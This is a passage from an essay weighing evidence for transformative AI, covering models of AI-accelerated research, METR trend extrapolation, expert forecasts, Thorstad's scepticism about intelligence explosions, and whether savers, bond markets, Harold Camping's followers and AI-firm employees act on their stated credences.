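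Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computers. They use three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing is needed to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort has too. So 1% more effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency.
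2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

For the feedback to sustain itself, the 0.065 points from a 1% gain in efficiency must raise research productivity by at least 1%, so each full point must raise it by at least 1/0.065, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

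At 9%, the feedback adds to research effort, but by less each round. An extra 1% of effort leads to about 0.6% more, then about 0.35% more, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4%. At 15% or above, the additions would not shrink. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, but could enter one soon because the effect has been getting stronger.

The threshold of 15% is very uncertain. Researchers have published several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, some for the whole training process and some for only its first stage. If we keep the other figures fixed, they give quite different thresholds:

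| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the estimated 9% already meets the threshold. But if it triples while research effort grows fivefold, the threshold rises to 23%. Growth models like this one can show which quantities matter and what particular values would imply, but they cannot give a reliable date while estimates of those quantities differ so much.

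An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing needed for that step to nothing, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. AI might rapidly get better at optimising code, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving much at management or medicine. Some kinds of superhuman machine could therefore arrive before transformative AI.

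But superintelligence does not require self-sustaining feedback. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and revenue from better models helps pay for more chips. If that continued for long enough, people could reach Chalmers's third step without an intelligence explosion. Shortages of electricity or money, or regulation, might stop this growth first.

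### Extrapolating METR's trend

Two of the economists say in a note for METR (2026) that they study this feedback to forecast capabilities. A simpler method is to extend the past trend. In January 2026 METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting from March 2026, the three rates give these dates:

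| Doubling time | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2030 |

The dates are only two and a half years apart, but they all depend on the trend continuing for seven more doublings, and they start from a figure at the limit of what METR can measure. Even if the trend holds, a model that completes year-long tasks half the time on METR's tests might not do so in an office, where goals change and nobody has written a scoring program.

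People have often extended curves too far. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal production. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

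Expecting a curve to flatten can be just as wrong. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to early figures on internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini note that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. A trend is good evidence of where the same measure will be in the near future, but weaker evidence about distant dates or effects that nobody has measured.

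### What the panel's 80% implies

Experts can consider factors that graphs leave out. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

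The 2050 date does not mean that the experts thought AGI would probably exist by then. A median date is the one by which the event has an even chance of having happened, and the experts gave this date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The 40% is only approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, which may come from different people. Suppose there were just three experts:

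| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Cara | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median expert gives only a 30% chance of AGI by 2050. If Ann and Cara swapped their figures in the second column, the two medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would rise to about 48%. The exact median chance can be calculated only from the experts' individual answers.

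On Chisholm's scale, then, AGI is probable before 2100 but not by 2050 for someone who trusts this panel. But a 40% chance can still be enough to act on. By the threshold formula, a precaution is worthwhile at 40% if its net benefit when AGI arrives is more than one and a half times the loss from taking it when AGI doesn't. Suppose a translator can take a £4,000 course that would save her £20,000 in lost earnings if AGI arrives by 2050 and nothing otherwise. She gains £16,000 after the fee if AGI arrives by then and loses £4,000 if it doesn't, so her threshold is 20%. She can therefore have good reason to take the course even if she thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2050.

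Expert forecasts can be too early or too late. Fisher and Severini criticise the surveys that Bostrom relied on in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and those who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. This would make the forecasts too early. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts also read the same papers and follow the same tests, so a hundred of their forecasts provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Their forecasts give an outsider a sensible starting credence, but not one precise enough to distinguish 35% from 45%.

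### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this are so improbable beforehand that they need exceptionally strong evidence.

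His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, the harvest jumps when they arrive and then slows again, unless somebody builds taller robots.

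Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop an explosion. If one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New factories take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

His last reason is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance on tasks such as chess and weather prediction has improved only linearly. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

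Thorstad finds the philosophical case for rapid growth weak. Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers produce correspondingly more intelligent machines, and points out that Alan Turing, with somewhat greater ability than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing machines. Bostrom suggests that the first human-level machines could improve quickly by reading whole libraries. Thorstad accepts that they might, but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue for long.

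The best reply is that diminishing returns don't stop growth if research effort rises fast enough. Thorstad himself notes that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving because companies spent much more on research. Machines that do research could supply the extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether that effort would be enough, and have so far found that it would fall short, though not by a wide margin.

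The argument about linear performance is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, which means a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR published one, the time horizon, the following year. It is less clear whether the time horizon grows as fast as the inputs to AI training. If computing for training grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the two together grow about 13-fold a year. The time horizon grows more slowly than that if it doubles every four months (about eightfold a year), but faster if it doubles every 89 days (about 17-fold).

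Thorstad's case is therefore strong against an intelligence explosion within days or months, but weaker against superintelligence within a century, which could arrive gradually. It hardly applies to transformative AI, which does not require machines far beyond human intelligence. He says that more modest economic claims about AI are contentious but deserve serious consideration.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

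In the 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a useful probability needs either a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of past house fires, and astronomers have a well-tested theory for predicting asteroid impacts. Nobody has either kind of evidence for human extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as feelings expressed in numbers.

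They add that a good forecasting record does not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred disasters whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. The usual scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so she would lose only 0.0001 points on each question and her record would look almost perfect, even though her estimates were 10,000 times too high.

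This objection is serious for precise estimates of extinction risk, but much weaker for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which can often be checked within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute checked its experts' forecasts this way and found that the experts had been too cautious.

Decision-makers cannot avoid probabilities altogether. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger's probability were below the threshold that would justify spending. In a 2023 study by the same institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Either estimate would justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.1%, but only the experts' estimate would justify one with a threshold of 1%. Since none of these estimates is very reliable, it makes sense to favour policies that hold up across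 a wide range of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's economic effects will take decades, because firms and institutions must reorganise to benefit from a new technology, as factories did with electricity. The executives' reports of little or no effect so far fit this view, but they also fit the early stages of a faster change, so they are weak evidence against transformative AI by 2050. A system that could do the reorganising itself might shorten the delay, except where the law or customers require a human to make the decision.

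### Faith in technology

Fisher and Severini revive the charge of 2012 in a more careful form, and cite Bringsjord and colleagues among the critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing religiously. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong ones, such as Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute between both groups and the sceptics turns on three questions that science cannot settle:

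- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it
- how far back in history, and how far ahead, one can sensibly look for patterns
- whether technological progress will be exponential, steady or stagnant

They conclude that people who are confident of AGI rely on "a sort of faith in technology". They add that this faith can help fulfil itself, since companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. But they say the arguments for AGI are difficult rather than impossible, especially in the weaker form, and that discrediting those arguments is not their main aim.

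The charge is fair against anyone who says that a law of history guarantees the Singularity. Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, and no evidence about computer chips could support that. Fisher and Severini also argue that apparently modest forecasts can rest on the same unstated assumption. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and used expert surveys instead, but many of those experts may have taken their forecast dates from people who reasoned like Kurzweil.

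The case against weaker forecasts is less convincing. A machine could transform an economy whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, so the first question matters much less for transformative AI than for AGI. A forecast for the next ten years also doesn't need a theory of all of history. The third question can be at least partly measured. Fisher and Severini describe it as a race between bottlenecks and innovations, and Cunningham and colleagues have made provisional estimates of that race for AI research. Their estimates may be wrong, but other people can correct them with better data. Those who expect an acceleration have also published the result that currently counts against it.

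Fisher and Severini accept that sceptics such as Modis also rely on untested beliefs about the shape of history. Someone who is sure that AI will not transform society by 2050 must think that current trends will stop in time or that their effects will remain small. A credence of 40% does not require certainty about either, and a person who would lower it after two years without progress is not treating it as an article of faith.

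## Whether people act on what they say they expect

Anyone can state a credence of 40%, or of 100%, without giving anything up. Condition (1) concerns what rational agents would do, so people's decisions about money and work can help show whether they hold the credences they state.

### Harold Camping's followers

Harold Camping, a radio preacher in California, calculated that Christ would take believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011, in an event known as the Rapture. Unlike most religious prophecies, his named a day, so economists could ask his followers to bet on it.

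In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered people who expected Christ to return on a particular date a choice between $5 at once and larger amounts, up to $500, about four weeks later, when the date would have passed. They offered the same choices to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but do not say when.

Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 at once even to $500 later, while most of the Adventists would wait for a modestly larger sum. Suppose a follower has a credence p that he will have no use for the later money because the Rapture will have come. A later payment of X dollars is then worth (1 − p) × X to him on average, so he should prefer the $5 only if

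p > 1 − 5/X

| Later payment he turns down | Lowest credence in the Rapture that would explain it |
|---|---|
| $10 | 50% |
| $50 | 90% |
| $100 | 95% |
| $500 | 99% |

This calculation leaves out impatience and distrust. Someone who thought the researchers had only one chance in 200 of paying would turn down the $500 whatever they believed about the Rapture. The comparison with the Adventists makes distrust a less likely explanation, since they were asked to trust the same researchers for the same four weeks. Distrust would still explain the result if Camping's followers were much more suspicious of strangers than Adventists are.

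The choices might also overstate how confident the followers were. Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as a "demand for beliefs", following the logic of Pascal's Wager. A person may value holding a belief enough to keep it even when it costs money. A follower who is only 60% confident should value the later $500 at $200. But if he fears that taking it would be a sign of doubt, and that Christ leaves doubters behind, he has a strong reason to refuse. He might also refuse because he would be ashamed to tell his friends. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish near certainty from a weaker belief that someone is determined not to betray. Still, the choices are strong evidence that the followers weren't only talking, because people seldom give up $495 for something they only claim to believe.

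Some followers gave up far more. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings advertising the date. His spending is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it gives no reason to think the Rapture was coming. When the date passed, Camping announced that an invisible judgement had taken place and that the world would end on 21 October, which is the kind of retreat Flew complained of.

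### Why interest rates should rise

People who expect transformative AI also have to decide how much to save and borrow, and those decisions affect the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 that this rate should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. In both cases people have less reason to save, so lenders become scarcer and borrowers have to pay higher rates.

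Their formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer to spend similar amounts each year.

Suppose a woman spends £30,000 this year and expects to spend £39,000 next year, a rise of 30%. If σ is 1, the value to her of an extra pound is inversely proportional to how much she already spends, so a pound next year is worth about 77p today. If she also discounts next year by 1%, it is worth about 76p, so she will lend a pound only if she gets back at least £1.31. With ordinary growth of 2%, she would accept £1.03. If she expects that growth but also a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within the year, she has only a 90% chance of being able to spend the repayment, so she will want about £1.14.

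| What lenders expect over the next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 3% |
| Growth of 30% | 31% |
| Growth of 2%, and a 10% chance of extinction | 14% |

Actual rates were far below those in the last two rows. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is probably not coming in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong. They estimate that if investors are wrong, people who bet on rising rates could share at least $1 trillion in profits from US government bonds alone.

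The argument is much stronger against confident forecasts of rapid growth within ten years than against less certain forecasts of growth decades away. On the same assumptions, if investors were sure that consumption would grow by 2% a year for five years and then by 30% a year for the next five, the ten-year real rate should be about 16%. At the end of 2022 it was 1.6%. If they instead saw only a 40% chance of 30% annual growth in the last five years of a 30-year bond's life, the 30-year rate should be about 4.2%, a little over one point higher than without AI. That rate rose by more than one and a half points between March and December 2022, so nobody could confidently detect such an expectation by looking at it. Chow and colleagues themselves say that market rates are decisive evidence only against the shortest forecasts, of ten years or less.

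The bet on rising rates also has a drawback for anyone who expects extinction. A trader who makes it benefits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. If they realise at the last moment, her profit will be as worthless to her as the later $500 was to Camping's followers. She may therefore not make the bet, and the rate may stay low even though she is right.

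### Whether growth must raise rates

Economists have long struggled to show that expected growth raises interest rates, partly because they had to guess lenders' inflation expectations. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using inflation-linked bonds and professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They found that higher growth expectations were associated with higher long-term real rates. But their data come from ordinary times, and they define transformative AI as causing either extinction or growth of more than 30% a year, so applying the finding to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

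The economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean new goods as well as more of the old ones. A man who expects to be twice as rich may have little use for a second car, but he has a good reason to save if he thinks doctors will soon be able to sell him thirty more years of health.

A more damaging objection is that the gains from growth may be shared unevenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. In his baseline case, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go largely to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect their wages to become less valuable, so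 they save more and accept a lower rate.

Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would make little difference, because the rich hold most of the wealth and so their preferences dominate asset prices. The dispute therefore depends on whether the people who will gain from AI also set the price of safe bonds. Maresca's model awkwardly implies that the extra return on shares over safe loans grows from 6% to more than 20%, which would give bondholders a very strong reason to buy shares. But the model doesn't have to be exactly right to weaken the original argument. If people who expect transformative AI might push rates in either direction, a low rate is weak evidence about whether they expect it.

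### Bond yields when companies release new models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around the release dates of AI models. Their first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose government bonds because AI should affect them only if it changes something much broader than one company's profits, which alone can raise a share price.

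Long-term yields fell around these releases, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and were still lower six weeks later. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, so yields fall when prices rise. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%. (An MIT Sloan article on the first version mistakenly says that bond prices fell.) The decline in yields usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access.

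To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. After allowing for the number of different bonds they had examined, they found that changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days either side.

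They also divided the releases according to Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, for which the chance figures were 0.7% and 4%. This is the best evidence in the study that the bonds were responding to AI, because other news could explain the pattern only if it happened to coincide mainly with the first group.

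Some doubts remain because more than half of the release dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The two releases of 14 March 2023 also came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, though the falls around the impressive releases persist when the researchers drop any single date. Oddly, the share price of NVIDIA, which makes chips for several of the AI companies, mostly didn't move unusually around the releases. If investors were learning something important about AI, one would expect that price to react first.

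Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summed up the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper as "No". According to Chow and colleagues' formula, news that made investors expect explosive growth or extinction should have raised yields. But Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

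In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or see less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy so rich that saving is pointless. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, each release would have to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability, both of which are hard to believe. The yearly probability could fall by 2.9 points only if it started at 2.9% or higher. A 2.9% chance every year amounts to a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years, and hardly anyone thinks bond investors expected that in 2022.

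Andrews and Farboodi found that long-dated ordinary government bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. Extreme outcomes cannot be the only cause of this change. If an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked one mature on the same day, both would be worthless to people who were extinct, so a change in the chance of extinction would alter both prices in the same proportion. Investors must also have changed their minds about a future in which money still matters.

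Other economists explain the falls without supposing that investors became gloomier about growth. Maresca proposes that the people who price safe bonds expect to lose from AI. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and that they save much of what they gain, which drives rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

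Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared releases of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, yields fell around the closed releases but rose around the open ones, a difference that none of the accounts above easily explains. One possible reason is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's explanation, but two small groups of releases could differ for many other reasons.

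The study shows that investors probably learn something from AI releases that matters beyond the AI industry, but it cannot show how probable they think transformative AI is. Prices can move because investors raise their estimate of that probability from 1% to 2%, or because they expect an ordinary improvement in productivity. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

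### Saving and studying under a threat

There is better evidence that people change their plans when they expect to live longer or die sooner. Chow and colleagues describe research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live.

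These people had a test result or could see neighbours recovering. There is less evidence for events that nobody has observed. A few studies found that Americans saved less during the Cold War if they thought nuclear war was more likely, but Chow and colleagues consider those studies severely limited.

Paying into a pension does not show that someone who predicts disaster from AI is insincere. Suppose a man has £90,000 to last him two decades, with no interest and no other income, and an extra pound is worth half as much to him if he is already spending twice as much. If he is sure to live through both decades, he should spend £45,000 in each. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die before the second, he should spend £60,000 in the first and keep £30,000. Even at 90% he should keep about £8,000, because he would need it badly if he survived. His belief should therefore make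 him save less, but an observer who knows only that he has a pension cannot tell how much he would have saved without it.

Someone who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, while someone who expects it to kill her has a reason to save less. Two people who think transformative AI is equally likely could therefore change their saving in opposite directions, and a survey that asked only about saving might find no average effect. Answers about study and careers are hard to interpret because people can make the same choice for different reasons. A student who switches from translation to nursing may expect AI to transform the economy, or she may only have noticed that translation software has improved. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask what she expects to happen to nurses.

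### Researchers and employees

In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction, or to something similarly permanent and severe, at 10%. The respondents were still working in the field. They may not have meant the number, or may not have thought about its implications. But a researcher could also mean it and reasonably stay, if she thinks that someone else would do her job and that leaving would not prevent the outcome.

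Staying in a job is weak evidence of disbelief. Suppose that in a given year 10% of employees who sincerely expect a catastrophe would resign, as would 2% of the others. A resignation then multiplies the odds that an employee is sincere by 5 (the Bayes factor). Staying multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which lowers them by only 8%.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on the pace of AI development. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it can annoy an employer, and people whose pay depends on their company's growth have some reason not to question its speed. The letter is therefore reasonable evidence that many of the signers are worried. It is weaker evidence about the views of those who did not sign, since some people agree with a letter but dislike its wording or fear for their jobs.

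Some of the signers work with systems that the public has not seen, so their worry may be based on evidence that outsiders lack. Working for Family Radio gave Camping's followers no such evidence about the Rapture. Still, the signers who are colleagues see the same test results and talk to one another, so their signatures are no more independent than the reports of witnesses who may have copied each other. An outsider would learn more from the test results than from the signatures.

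Companies also act on forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who argue that American technology firms' large investments in AI, together with industry forecasts, imply that the firms expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. Investments this large are hard to dismiss as talk, but a company can rationally make them while thinking that transformative AI is unlikely, if being unprepared for it would mean losing most of its business to a competitor. Suppose a firm would lose $900 billion in value by being unprepared, and preparing costs $100 billion, which it would recover only if the technology arrived. Its threshold credence is 100/(900 + 100), or 10%. If it spent the money, its directors' credence would probably be above 10%, but their reasons for it might be good or bad.
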